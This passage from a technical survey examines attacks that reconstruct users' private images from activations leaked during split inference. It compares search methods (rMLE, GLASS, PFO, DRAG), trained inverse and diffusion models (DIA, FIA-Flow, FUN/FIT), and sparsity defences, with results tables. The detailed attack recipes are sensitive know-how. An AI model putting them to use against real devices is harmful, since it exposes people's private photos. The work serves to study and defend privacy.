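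The fall in SSIM could mean that the deeper features no longer determined the picture, in which case a device could protect its user by running a few more layers. But total variation is a very weak description of a photograph, since it doesn't score a face any better than a smear of similar colours, so the attack may only have made poor use of those features.

### An untrained network as the prior

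A stronger prior can come from an untrained network. In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) gave an image-generating convolutional network random weights and a fixed random input, then adjusted the weights until its output fitted a single damaged picture. Such a network can eventually reproduce almost anything, including static, but it fits natural images much faster than noise or scrambled pixels. Stopping early therefore tends to give a clean picture. When they restored a heavily compressed image, the blocky artefacts were gone after 2,400 steps but had returned by 50,000, because the network had learned to copy the damage as well.

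The preference for natural images comes from the network's structure. Convolutions apply the same few weights everywhere and build large shapes out of smaller ones, which suits photographs but not random noise. Ulyanov and colleagues also inverted AlexNet this way, and judged the results much better than those with total variation and in many ways at least as natural as those of a network trained to do the inversion.

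*DISCO* (Singh, Chopra and colleagues, 2020) turned this into an attack called likelihood maximization (LM). The attacker generates an image with an untrained network, passes it through the device's layers, and compares the resulting features with the leaked ones. The attacker then uses the gradient to update the generator's weights instead of the pixels. This requires the device's weights but no example images. Singh and colleagues start the generator from random weights, although some later papers describe it as pre-trained.

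LM clearly improves on rMLE. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* compared the two attacks on small face pictures in 2025, and LM scored about five decibels higher at both the shallowest and deepest of three split points. Both attacks used the same features, so some of the apparent protection from depth was due to the weakness of the older attack.

### Searching inside an image generator

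An attacker who knows that the victim's pictures are faces can use a much more specific prior. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trained on faces learns to turn short lists of random numbers into realistic images. If the attacker searches over these lists instead of over pixels, every candidate looks like a face or close to one.

In 2023, Li, Yang and colleagues, in *GAN You See Me?*, built the attack GLASS on StyleGAN, a family of GANs that work in two stages. The first stage converts the random list z into another list, w, which controls the style of the image. The second stage builds the image layer by layer, and each layer receives its own copy of w. GLASS searches these two spaces in turn:

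1. It first searches over z, with a penalty that keeps z close to the random lists the GAN saw in training. A small change in z can alter many aspects of the face at once, which helps the search jump out of local optima.
2. It then converts the best z into w, makes ten copies for a 64 by 64 pixel picture, and adjusts each copy separately. This allows finer corrections, since one copy can change the hair or lighting with less effect on the rest.

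Li and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18, a common convolutional classifier, that they had trained to label celebrity photographs as attractive or not. The GAN's training pictures showed other people. At the network's third block, GLASS reduced the average LPIPS over 40 faces to 0.140, from 0.298 with LM. At the fifth block, GLASS still produced faces with features very similar to the originals, while rMLE and LM revealed nothing useful. LM nevertheless came first at this block on a score that rates how natural an image looks without comparing it to the original, although its outputs were almost pure noise. Li and colleagues therefore left that score out when they tested defences.

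A GAN also limits what the attacker can recover. StyleGAN normally uses 512 numbers for z, so the second stage of GLASS adjusts 5,120 numbers to describe a picture that contains 12,288. If no setting of those numbers produces a particular scar or background, GLASS can't reproduce it, even if the features record it clearly.

*Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) introduced progressive feature optimization (PFO), which loosens this limit gradually. PFO begins much as GLASS does, by finding a good z and then a good w. It then splits the generator into blocks and adjusts the first block's output directly, along with w. It feeds the result into the second block, adjusts that block's output, and so on to the end. Early blocks govern the overall shape of the face and later ones the details, so the search settles the overall shape first.

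An unrestricted search could drift into the many block outputs that the generator would never produce by itself, and stop producing faces. PFO therefore requires the sum of the absolute changes at each block to stay within a set radius (an ℓ1-ball constraint).

The comparison used a ResNet-18 and 64 by 64 pixel faces, with a GAN trained on a separate part of the same face collection. These are the PSNR scores in decibels:

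| Method | Prior | Shallow split | Middle split | Deep split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rMLE | smoothness | 24.1 | 21.3 | 14.1 |
| LM | untrained network | 28.9 | 24.0 | 19.1 |
| GLASS | GAN, searched through z and w | 29.3 | 25.5 | 20.3 |
| PFO | GAN, searched block by block | 33.1 | 27.4 | 21.8 |

PFO gains most over GLASS at the shallow split, where the features record details that GLASS's generator cannot produce. In an ablation that removed the limit on changes, PFO still scored 32.2 decibels at the shallow split. At the middle split it scored 24.4, no better than the 24.5 it reached without the block-by-block search, and its LPIPS was worse. The extra freedom of that search therefore helped even without the limit near the input, where the features could guide it, but deeper in the network it helped only when the prior constrained it.

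### DRAG: guiding a diffusion model

GANs work best on narrow subjects such as aligned faces, while diffusion models cover a much wider range of images. Diffusion models learn to estimate the noise added to a picture. To generate a new picture, they start from pure noise and remove it a little at a time.

Lei, Chen and Chen (2025), in *DRAG*, steer this process with leaked features. Their prior is Stable Diffusion v1.5, a publicly available image generator that works on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and converts it to pixels with a decoder. At noise level t, the latent is a blend:

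noisy latent = √α × clean latent + √(1 − α) × noise

α starts close to 0, so the latent is nearly all noise at first, and α rises towards 1 as the picture emerges. DRAG starts from a random latent and repeats the following cycle.

1. **Denoised estimate.** The diffusion model predicts the noise, and the attacker solves the blend for the clean latent. If α is 0.64, the blend is 0.8 × clean + 0.6 × noise, so an entry of 0.7 with a predicted noise of 0.5 gives a clean value of (0.7 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.5. The decoder turns the estimate into a picture. This detour is necessary because the victim's network learned from clean pictures, and its features for a noisy one are an unreliable guide.
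2. **Feature distance.** The attacker runs this picture through the device's layers and measures how far its features are from the leaked ones.
3. **Gradient.** Backpropagation through the device's layers, the decoder and the diffusion model shows how to change the noisy latent to reduce the distance. DRAG caps the size of this gradient and smooths it with those of earlier steps.
4. **Guided step.** An ordinary sampler would now move to the next lower noise level by removing some noise and adding a little fresh noise. DRAG replaces the fresh noise with a mixture of random noise and the direction that improves the match. It then scales the mixture to the length that random noise would typically have, so that the latent stays within the range the diffusion model can handle.
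5. **Re-noising.** The attacker adds enough noise to return to the previous level and goes through the cycle again. One guided step is too few, because the relation between picture and features is so irregular.

DRAG runs the cycle 16 times at each of 250 noise levels, for a total of 4,000 times. The estimate in the first step is roughly an average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy latent. Early on, when the noise is high, this average is blurry, so the leaked features can influence only the broad layout and colours. As the noise falls, they can also influence details.

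The mixture in the fourth step has the same role as λ. With too little guidance, the model produces a realistic image of something else. Too much guidance improves the feature match but makes the image less realistic, much as Mahendran and Vedaldi found when they weakened their smoothness penalty.

### Results on CLIP and DINOv2

Lei and colleagues attacked three general-purpose image encoders whose weights anyone can download. Two came from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, and the third was DINOv2, which Meta trained on pictures without labels. The test set had 30 pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, ten each from MSCOCO (everyday scenes), FFHQ (faces) and ImageNet (objects and animals).

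The main target, CLIP-ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer. It cuts a picture into 196 patches and represents each as a list of 768 numbers, called a token. Twelve layers then update the tokens, passing information between them. The table gives MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that compares images at several scales, with LPIPS in brackets. Layer 0 is the point before the first layer.

| Split after | rMLE | LM | GLASS | DRAG |
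|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0.89 (0.07) | 0.96 (0.02) | 0.87 (0.15) | 0.96 (0.05) |
| Layer 3 | 0.86 (0.09) | 0.97 (0.02) | 0.91 (0.06) | 0.95 (0.04) |
| Layer 6 | 0.69 (0.26) | 0.86 (0.08) | 0.71 (0.14) | 0.90 (0.05) |
| Layer 9 | 0.50 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.21) | 0.39 (0.43) | 0.80 (0.10) |
| Layer 12 | 0.39 (0.59) | 0.26 (0.60) | 0.24 (0.58) | 0.67 (0.19) |

Near the input, LM does slightly better than DRAG, although its network was never trained on photographs. The features there determine almost every detail of the image, so a trained prior mainly hurts the reconstruction. For example, Stable Diffusion's decoder cannot reproduce every fine texture exactly. DRAG becomes the best method at layer 6, and by layer 12 it is the only one of the four with an MS-SSIM above 0.4.

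With 30 pictures, the gap at layer 12 is too large to be due to chance, but the small differences at layers 0 and 3 may well be. GLASS used one GAN for faces and another, trained on ImageNet, for everything else. It performed about as well as DRAG on faces, but general photographs lowered its averages. When the split was deep, the ImageNet GAN produced obvious artefacts even on ImageNet pictures.

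On DINOv2 at layer 12, DRAG reached an MS-SSIM of 0.76, compared with 0.45 for the best older method. Its lead was smaller on CLIP-RN50, a convolutional encoder, where it scored 0.52 after the last block and LM scored 0.44. Transformers have replaced convolutional networks in many products, and judging by these results, their deep features protect the input less, at least when the device sends all the tokens.

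Lei and colleagues also reported a third score, the similarity of the two images according to DINO, an older relative of DINOv2. This score is somewhat suspect when DINOv2 is the target. At layer 12, LM had an apparently good DINO score of 0.89, but its LPIPS of 0.62 was the worst of the four methods. This is probably because optimising an image to match DINOv2's features also makes it match on the closely related DINO, even if the two images look different to a person.

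A DRAG run took about 33 minutes, LM took 24 and rMLE took 7. GLASS took about 21 minutes with the face GAN and 97 with the ImageNet one. These times would hardly matter to an attacker interested in a few particular pictures, but they would be a problem for one who wanted to reconstruct everything a busy server receives. Lei and colleagues also tried starting DRAG from the output of a trained inverse network, which gives it a rough picture to refine.

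### Why the prior matters more with depth

One explanation is that deeper features rule out fewer pictures. Mahendran and Vedaldi's measurements fit this well. When they made the smoothness penalty a hundred times stronger, the mismatch in features rose from 10% to 41% at AlexNet's first layer, but only from 5.3% to 8.5% at the last. So many pictures matched the last layer's features that the search could find a smooth one with little increase in mismatch. The prior, rather than the leak, then determines which matching picture the search returns.

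This cannot be the whole explanation for transformers. After every layer, CLIP has 196 tokens of 768 numbers each, or 150,528 numbers in total, exactly as many as the picture contains. Some of these numbers may be redundant, but the encoder never reduces the picture to a much smaller set, as AlexNet does with its final 1,000 outputs, and DRAG's results confirm that a lot of information about the picture survives to layer 12.

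The other explanation is that depth makes the search harder even when the features still contain the information. Each extra layer makes the relation between pixels and features more nonlinear and creates more local optima. Li and colleagues attribute GLASS's weaker results at deep splits to these optima. In DRAG, smoothing the gradients with Adam, a standard optimisation method, significantly improved the reconstructions from layer 12. This supports the explanation, since smoothing adds no information about the picture. A good prior helps by keeping the search among realistic pictures, where the victim's network responds sensibly to small changes.

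The final feature distance can help distinguish the two explanations. If a bad reconstruction matches the leaked features almost perfectly, the features did not determine the picture, and a better search would not help without a better prior. If a large mismatch remains, the search got stuck, and the features may contain more information than the attack extracted. A defender who tests a system with rMLE and gets a grey smear should check the final distance before concluding that the system is private.

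Methods with stronger priors do not always rank higher in the table. At layer 12, rMLE's smoothness penalty produced a better MS-SSIM than LM's untrained network or GLASS's GAN. A prior helps only if it suits the pictures and the search can move through it, and DRAG lost most of its lead when Stable Diffusion was replaced with a model trained only on bedrooms. Trying several priors on the same features is therefore more informative than trying one. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), a study of how to decode what people see from their brain activity, examines its image features this way. It inverts them by adjusting pixels directly, then with an untrained network, and finally with guided diffusion.

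### The assumption of complete, exact features

All these results assume that the attacker has every activation of a known layer, in the right order and without errors. This assumption holds for a curious server in ordinary split inference, but not for an attacker who measures power or timing.

The matching objective treats every leaked value as correct, so the search can go badly wrong when values are missing. Suppose the device in the two-pixel example sends 0 instead of 0.1 for unit C, and the attacker doesn't know that it dropped the value. The search may then settle on (0.5, 0.1), a wrong image whose features exactly match those the attacker received, (0.4, 0, 0). An attacker who knew that C was missing could leave it out of the comparison, but would then have only one equation for two pixels. Lei and colleagues tested DRAG on features that defences had altered. The strongest of these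 defences made DRAG fail until they changed the distance to ignore the channels that the device had probably removed.

The search also needs the weights to compute the gradient. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* tested PFO with query-only access, using a method that estimates a good direction by trying many small changes. PSNR at the shallow split fell from 33.1 decibels to 19.3, although the features were still exact.

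DRAG's results also don't cover every message a device might send after layer 12. Lei and colleagues gave the attacker the tokens for all the patches. A device that ran all of CLIP-ViT-B/16 and sent only its final summary of the picture would reveal 512 numbers instead of about 150,000. In 2019, He and colleagues recommended a similar approach, running at least one fully connected layer on the device, because such a layer mixes the whole picture into a much shorter list. DRAG's success with complete sets of tokens does not refute that advice.

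The test pictures may also have made the attack look stronger than it would be on private ones. MSCOCO, FFHQ and ImageNet all consist of photographs from the web, and Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast number of web images, so its training data could include some of the test pictures or near copies of them. Photographs that have never been online would be a stricter test.

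## Experiments with exact features: trained inverse models

A search such as DRAG starts over for every picture and needs the victim's weights. An inverse network avoids both problems. The attacker runs many known pictures through the victim's layers, records the features each one produces, and trains a second network to turn features back into pictures. The training happens only once, and reconstructing a picture from new features then takes seconds or less.

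### Learning from pairs

If x₁, x₂ and so on are the known pictures and g is the inverse network, the simplest training objective is to minimise

sum over all pairs of ‖g(f(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖²

Unlike a search, this objective compares pictures with pictures and uses f only to produce the pairs, so query-only access is enough.

An inverse network also has no starting guess to get stuck at, as the search did at (0.2, 0.5) in the two-pixel example. Suppose the attacker queries the model with thousands of random two-pixel pictures. Only one picture gives the features (0.4, 0, 0.1), so a well-trained inverse network will output something close to (0.6, 0.2). About a quarter of the pictures switch all three units off and give (0, 0, 0). These pictures fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and the network learns to output their average, about (0.17, 0.5).

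The example also shows when the choice of auxiliary data matters. If the attacker trained on darker pictures than the victim takes, the answer for (0, 0, 0) would be too dark. But the answer for (0.4, 0, 0.1) would still be right, as long as the training set included some pictures like that.

He and colleagues, who introduced inverse networks as an attack on split inference, list the ability to query the model as the only strict requirement. Knowing the victim's training data, or similar data, helps but is optional. In *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that attackers could target face-recognition databases as well as messages in transit. These databases store a list of features for each enrolled person, which the system compares with new faces. Somebody who copied one would have thousands of lists to invert, and a separate search for each would be slow.

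### The convolutional decoder and its blur

Researchers first built such networks to study image classifiers. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet. The decoder for the last layer takes 1,000 numbers, passes them through three fully connected layers and arranges the result as 256 maps of four by four. Five up-convolutions then turn these maps into a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels. An up-convolution spreads the values over a grid twice as wide and twice as high, with zeros in between, then fills the gaps with a convolution. The decoder took about 5 milliseconds per picture, compared with the 6 seconds Mahendran and Vedaldi had reported for their search.

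As usual with squared error, the results were blurry. Dosovitskiy and Brox treated the blur as a measurement, since the output is blurry where the images that fit the features differ. Even from AlexNet's last layer, the decoder recovered the colours and rough positions of objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search had lost both at that depth, although its images looked sharper. The last layer therefore still contained colour information that the search had failed to recover.

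The error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one, which supports He and colleagues' advice to run at least one fully connected layer on the device. To find out why deep layers lose detail, Dosovitskiy and Brox retrained AlexNet's layers together with the decoder, solely to reconstruct images. The error at deep layers fell sharply, and images reconstructed from the fifth convolutional layer were almost perfect. That layer is therefore large enough to hold nearly all of the image, and most of the loss there came from training AlexNet to classify.

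Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DIA*, tested the 2019 inverse network on the small CIFAR-10 classifier from He and colleagues' experiments. They measured an SSIM of 0.685 after the fourth convolutional layer and 0.435 after the sixth. He and colleagues' search method, rMLE, had scored 0.694 and 0.163 at the same points. The two sets of scores come from different implementations, so the small gap at the fourth layer is not meaningful. At the sixth, however, the inverse network did much better, even though its attacker lacked the classifier's weights. This is probably because the network had learned what CIFAR-10 images look like, while rMLE assumed only that images are smooth.

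Researchers tried early on to remove the blur. In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), the same two researchers added an adversarial loss. Another network learns to tell reconstructions from real photographs, and the loss penalizes the decoder whenever that network succeeds. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) trained a model that can return several different pictures for the same features, instead of one compromise between them.

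### Diffusion models that take features as input

Unlike the diffusion model in DRAG, a conditional diffusion model receives the features as an additional input during training, so it needs no gradients from the victim's network. In DIA, the attack by Chen and colleagues, one training step works as follows:

1. Take a training picture and query the victim's layers for its features.
2. Pick one of 1,000 noise levels at random and add that much noise to the picture.
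3. Give the model the noisy picture and the features, and let it predict the noise.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the squared error of its prediction.

The attacker reconstructs a private picture by starting from pure noise and removing the predicted noise in 1,000 steps, with the leaked features as input at every step. This took less than a minute.

The way the features enter the model strongly affects reconstruction quality. Attaching them to the noisy input image often produced obvious artefacts, and Chen and colleagues suspected that the features' influence faded as they passed through the network. They therefore added a companion network that processes only the features and passes its results to the main network at every stage. When they replaced it with cross-attention, the usual way of feeding a text prompt to an image generator, SSIM at the fourth layer fell from 0.939 to 0.513.

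With the companion network, DIA beat the 2019 inverse network at the fourth layer, raising PSNR from 23.4 to 31.8 decibels. The older decoder must have missed a lot of information that was in the features. It was trained to produce the conditional mean, which has the lowest possible expected squared error, so inventing plausible detail can't explain DIA's gain. At the sixth layer, DIA gained only 0.3 decibels, and SSIM rose from 0.435 to 0.504.

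Chen and colleagues trained these attack models on 40,000 pictures from the victim's own training set. They also trained on Tiny-ImageNet, another collection of small photographs, after removing 35 categories that resembled those in CIFAR-10. DIA's SSIM then fell from 0.939 to 0.934 at the fourth layer and from 0.504 to 0.476 at the sixth. As in the two-pixel example, the mismatch hurt reconstruction more where the features contained less information about the picture.

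On a small vision transformer, DIA scored above 0.95 after the third, sixth and ninth of twelve blocks. Some of the finer differences look like luck. After the sixth block, the model trained on the mismatched pictures reached 38.6 decibels and the one trained on matching pictures only 27.8, although one would expect matching pictures to give the better result.

DIA's pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) generated 256 by 256 pictures using MiniSD, a small variant of Stable Diffusion. They froze MiniSD and trained a ControlNet, which copies some of its blocks, takes in the features and adds its output to that of the original blocks. The connecting layers start at zero, so training begins with a generator that already works. The researchers wanted to understand classifiers, so they sought a realistic picture that the classifier processes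 like the original, even if the pixels differ.

FeatInv reconstructs pictures from the last grid of features before the classifier averages over all positions. For ResNet-50, the grid has seven by seven positions with 2,048 values each. Neukirch and colleagues reconstructed 10,000 ImageNet pictures and checked whether the classifier's top label for the original was among its top five for the reconstruction. For ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional classifier, this was true of 94% of the pictures. The share fell to 42% when they averaged the grid into a single list of values before reconstructing the pictures.

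The classifier performs this averaging next anyway, so a device could do it before sending the features. Accuracy would not change, and the attack would have much less information to use. This only helps if the server just needs to classify the picture, because locating objects requires the grid.

### Flow matching, and an attack in one step

Diffusion models usually need many steps. Flow matching is a related method that learns straight paths from a starting point z₀, such as random noise, to the latent z₁ of a training picture. At time t, between 0 and 1, the path has reached

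z_t = (1 − t) × z₀ + t × z₁

It moves at the constant velocity z₁ − z₀. A network v, which sees only the current point and the time, learns to predict the velocity by minimising

average of ‖v(z_t, t) − (z₁ − z₀)‖²

Different paths can pass through the same point. Suppose a latent has one number, and one path runs from 0.2 to 1.0 and another from 0.5 to 0.1. Both are at 0.4 when t is 0.25, but their velocities are 0.8 and −0.4. If the two paths are equally common, the best prediction of the velocity at that point is the average, 0.2.

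To generate a picture, the attacker picks a new z₀ and repeatedly moves a short distance in the predicted direction. Although each prediction is an average, small enough steps turn the collection of starting points into a collection of realistic latents. A single step from t = 0 to t = 1 would instead land on the average of all the targets for that starting point, so the result would be blurry again.

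FIA-Flow, from *What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025), needs only one flow step because it starts close to the picture's true latent. An alignment network, which is an ordinary inverse network except that it outputs a latent, first estimates this latent from the features. Decoding the estimate directly gives a blurred picture, so a flow based on Stable Diffusion 2.1 then moves it towards the true latent. Ren and colleagues add penalties for the finished picture's LPIPS and pixel error to the flow-matching loss, which trains the single step to produce sharp detail.

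FIA-Flow was tested on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. At the end of ResNet-50's last stage, the alignment network alone reached a PSNR of 20.4 decibels, and a classifier identified the correct category in 4.4% of its reconstructions. Adding the flow left PSNR almost unchanged, at 20.3 decibels, but raised recognition to 36.8%. A search with an untrained network as the prior, which needs ResNet-50's weights, reached 27.3%. At points in the first three of ResNet-50's four stages, recognition with FIA-Flow stayed at about 70%. The classifier was also a ResNet-50, which may inflate these figures, but FIA-Flow also reached 42.8% on features from the last block of DINOv2, well ahead of the other methods tested.

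FIA-Flow needed only 4,096 training pairs because Stable Diffusion had already learned from a huge collection of photographs, so FIA-Flow only had to learn to translate features into latents. With 128 pairs, PSNR at the last stage fell to 19.0 decibels and recognition to 27.7%. After training on ImageNet alone, FIA-Flow also beat three search methods on COCO's everyday scenes, where an object detector's results on the reconstructions agreed more often with its results on the originals.

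The best number of steps depended on the purpose. Using five steps instead of one at the last stage lowered PSNR by 0.7 decibels, but a vision-language model judged that the reconstruction showed the same main object as the original in 37% of cases, up from 18%.

### Predicting an average and an uncertainty

FIA-Flow always returns the same picture for the same features, even when many pictures fit them. Its flow also receives only an estimate made from the features, not the features themselves. Perera and colleagues argue that such a flow is only guaranteed to turn the whole collection of estimates into a realistic collection of pictures, so a particular estimate could become a realistic picture that doesn't fit the leak. Their method, from November 2026, changes both the starting point and the flow.

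A feature uncertainty network (FUN) first predicts the average latent μ of the pictures that fit the features, and then how their latents vary around μ. Nearby values often vary together. In the two-pixel example, suppose only unit A leaks and equals 0.4. The pictures that fit lie on the line from (0.4, 0) to (1, 0.6), their average is (0.7, 0.3), and each pixel has a standard deviation of about 0.17. Independent noise in each pixel might raise one and lower the other, giving (0.87, 0.13), which would change A to 0.74. Noise that moves both pixels by the same amount keeps A at 0.4. The covariance captures this link between the pixels because it records how strongly each pair of values varies together.

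A full covariance would be impractical. The latent of a 512 by 512 picture has 16,384 values, which would take about 134 million numbers per picture. FUN therefore predicts a triangular matrix A (unrelated to the unit), whose product with its own transpose is the covariance. An entry can be nonzero only if it links values at the same position or within a five by five window, which leaves fewer than a million entries. If r is the difference between the true latent and μ, FUN learns A by minimising

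½‖A⁻¹r‖² + the sum of the logarithms of A's diagonal entries

For a single value with predicted spread a, this is r²/(2a²) + log a. The first term is large when the spread is too small, and the second is large when it is too big, so the best spread is the typical size of the error.

The second part of the method is a flow called feature informed transport (FIT). It also starts from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and added layers rescale and shift its activations at each position according to the features there. Reconstructing a picture takes five steps:

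1. FUN predicts μ from the leaked features.
2. FUN predicts A, and the lengths of A's rows give σ, a map of how uncertain each latent value is.
3. The attacker draws a list of independent random numbers ε and computes the starting point, z₀ = μ + Aε.
4. FIT moves z₀ from t = 0 to t = 1, and its predicted velocity depends on the current point, the time, the features and σ. By default, this takes 20 evaluations of the network.
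5. The decoder turns the final latent into a picture.

Another draw of ε gives another picture for the same features.

### Nearly equal PSNR, very different pictures

Perera and colleagues trained their method and several earlier ones on 68,410 ImageNet pictures and tested them on 4,474 others. The victim models were ConvNeXt and Swin, trained to classify pictures; DINOv3, trained on pictures without labels; SigLIP 2, trained on pictures with text; and PE-Spatial, which also comes from image-text training. The table gives the results for ConvNeXt. The last column shows how often CLIP gave the reconstruction the same label as the original.

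| Method | PSNR (decibels) | LPIPS | Same CLIP label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoder | 20.85 | 0.648 | 24.1% |
| FIA-Flow, alignment only | 21.79 | 0.431 | 45.1% |
| FIA-Flow, one step | 21.86 | 0.201 | 77.5% |
| FeatInv | 15.17 | 0.346 | 72.4% |
| FUN and FIT | 20.78 | 0.171 | 80.6% |

The plain decoder and the new method do equally well on PSNR, but CLIP, which had never seen ConvNeXt's features, assigned the original image's label to 24% of the decoder's reconstructions and 81% of the new method's. Results for the other four victim models were similar, at 19% to 24% for the decoder and 79% to 81% for the new method. A matching label shows that the reconstruction preserved the picture's subject, but not necessarily every detail.

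Generating detail explains only part of the improvement, because the plain decoder was not very good. Like the decoder, FIA-Flow's alignment network produces a single, rather blurred estimate, but its PSNR is higher and its LPIPS much lower. The lead over FIA-Flow is modest. When Perera and colleagues ran FIA-Flow for five steps, it reached an LPIPS of 0.186 and CLIP agreement of 79.1%.

FeatInv scored far lower than the other methods on PSNR but had the best score on a measure that rates how good a picture looks without comparing it to the original. This fits its purpose, since it was not designed to recover the exact pixels.

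### Where the path should start

Perera and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by changing the starting point while keeping FIT. The segmentation score in the table measures how closely the outlines a model draws around objects in the reconstructions match those it draws in the originals.

| Starting point | PSNR (decibels) | LPIPS | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise unrelated to the features | 19.80 | 0.197 | 61.4 |
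| Predicted average, no noise | 21.24 | 0.262 | 44.4 |
| Average plus noise of one strength | 20.87 | 0.175 | 63.2 |
| Average plus noise of varying strength | 20.81 | 0.176 | 63.4 |
| Average plus correlated noise (FUN) | 20.78 | 0.171 | 65.9 |

The predicted average without noise was the worst starting point for the flow by LPIPS, although it had the best PSNR. Because it is the average of the pictures that fit, the average direction from it to them is zero, so the loss trains the flow to move little. Adding noise of a single strength brought most of the improvement. Varying the strength from value to value gave no clear further improvement, but letting nearby values vary together gave a small one.

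Giving the features to the flow mattered more than the starting point. When the flow used FUN's starting point but did not receive the features, LPIPS was 0.212 and the segmentation score was 56.7. These results were worse than when the flow started from unrelated noise and had the features throughout.

Changing the number of steps trades accuracy against realism within one trained model. With a single step, FIT returned roughly the average of the pictures that fit the features, with a PSNR of 21.87 decibels and an LPIPS of 0.421. With 20 evaluations, PSNR fell by 1.1 decibels and LPIPS improved to 0.171. Ideal random draws would have a PSNR 3 decibels lower than an ideal average. Because the measured drop was smaller, FIT's draws may vary less than the real pictures that fit the features, or its one-step average may be less accurate than it could be.

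An attacker who wants faster reconstructions can train a second flow on the start and end points that the first one produces, a technique called reflow. This lowered the one-step LPIPS to 0.184, compared with 0.201 for FIA-Flow. It also nearly doubled the training time on an A100 graphics processor, from 56 to 111 hours, while FIA-Flow took 103 hours.

### Search against learning

Lei and colleagues compared DRAG with an inverse network on the same 30 pictures and the same features from CLIP-ViT-B/16. They fine-tuned the victim on one half of ImageNet's training pictures and trained the inverse network on the other half. DRAG++ combines the two attacks by adding moderate noise to the inverse network's rough picture and then applying DRAG's guided denoising. The table gives MS-SSIM, with LPIPS in brackets.

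| Split after | Inverse network | DRAG | DRAG++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0.99 (0.01) | 0.96 (0.05) | 0.96 (0.05) |
| Layer 6 | 0.91 (0.18) | 0.90 (0.05) | 0.91 (0.05) |
| Layer 12 | 0.74 (0.36) | 0.67 (0.19) | 0.73 (0.17) |

Before the first layer, the inverse network had the best result on every score, so half an hour of searching did not improve on its single pass. At layer 12, it still had the best MS-SSIM but by far the worst LPIPS, the usual pattern for a blurred average. DRAG++ improved on DRAG on both scores at that layer. Its DINO similarity was 0.95, compared with 0.93 for DRAG and 0.67 for the inverse network. DRAG++ probably does better than DRAG because the rough picture already has about the right layout and colours, so the search starts near a good answer instead of from noise.

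The comparison was with the older, blurry type of inverse network. Lei and colleagues did not include a conditional generator, and neither Ren and colleagues nor Perera and colleagues ran DRAG, so it remains open whether the best search or the best trained model recovers more from the same features. DRAG has the advantage of using the victim's weights, and it checks every candidate against the leaked features. A trained model does not make this check on its own, but an attacker who can still query the victim's layers could add it by generating several pictures, running each through the layers and keeping the one whose features match best.

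Training FUN and FIT takes 56 hours, about as long as 100 runs of DRAG, ignoring differences in hardware. Searching is therefore faster for a handful of pictures, but training soon saves time on a steady stream from a camera. However, a trained model works for only one layer of one network, which Neukirch and colleagues list as a limitation of FeatInv. If a vendor updated a device's network, the attacker would have to collect new pairs and train again, though collecting them would not take long, since FIA-Flow produced usable results from 128 pairs.

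## Experiments with sparsity masks: positions without values

In top-k selection, a device saves bandwidth by sending only the positions and values of its k largest activations. Researchers have often argued that this sparse message also protects the user, because it contains much less than the full features.

### The case for sparsity as a defence

Some experiments support this argument. *Reducing Communication for Split Learning by Randomized Top-k Sparsification* (2023) reports a test on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 categories, where the device kept 3 of 128 activations. An inverse network trained for 1,000 epochs produced very blurry images with little information about the originals. Its error was even larger under randomized top-k, where the device occasionally keeps a smaller activation instead of one of the largest.

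Pham, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022), in *Binarizing Split Learning for Data Privacy Enhancement and Computation Reduction*, kept every position but reduced each activation to its sign, so the server received one bit per unit. Their evidence for privacy is weaker, because they mostly compared the feature maps directly with the picture. On CIFAR-10, SSIM was 0.1 with or without binarization, while a measure of the difference between the two distributions of values rose from 0.9 to 2.4 with binarization. A map with only two values will always have a different distribution from a photograph, and an attacker with an inverse network does not need the map to look like the picture. Pham and colleagues also argue that signs alone satisfy differential privacy, but that formal guarantee can't hold because it depends on randomness and the device computes the signs from the picture without any.

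In the one reconstruction attack tested, a dishonest server manipulates the training of the device's layers. With one convolution on the device, a classifier recognized 10% of the handwritten digits reconstructed from binarized features, compared with 71% for ordinary features. With two convolutions, the figures were 64% and 96%, so binarization no longer gave much protection.

*Leveraging Sparsity for Privacy in Collaborative Inference* (Höfler, Müller and Samek, 2026) proposes a more careful method, in which a small network on the device learns a sparse representation and the device then adds noise to both the positions and the values. The paper reports high accuracy at up to 97% sparsity, where the device keeps only 3% of the units, and better resistance to strong inversion attacks than existing defences. Because the method combines sparsity with noise, this result does not show how much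 sparsity achieves by itself.

In *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Sparse Coding Architectures*, Dibbo, Breuer and colleagues also use sparsity as a defence, but against attackers who recover training data by querying a trained model. Their results do not apply to leaked activations.

### Two messages from one picture

In August 2026, Hoefler and colleagues (the first author's name appears in both spellings), the three researchers behind the noise proposal, published a direct test of sparsity without noise. They split a ResNet-18 after its second stage. At that point, an image from TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 categories, produces 8,192 activations in 128 channels of eight by eight. At 95% sparsity, the device keeps the 409 largest activations across all channels.

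The study centres on two artificial messages, which the researchers call probes:

- **True mask, no values.** The attacker receives a 1 at each of the 409 positions and a 0 everywhere else.
- **True values, random positions.** The attacker receives the 409 values, but at positions drawn afresh for every picture.

In the two-pixel example, a device that keeps one unit for the picture (0.6, 0.2) keeps unit A, with a value of 0.4. With the first probe, the attacker learns only that A was the largest. With the second, the attacker receives the value 0.4, but it is assigned to A, B or C at random. Only the second probe should produce good reconstructions if the values reveal the picture, and only the first should if the positions do.

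The study uses two controls. One is a random mask, which carries no information about the picture. The other is a block-shuffled mask, made by cutting the true mask into blocks and rearranging them differently for each picture. This preserves local patterns but not their positions.

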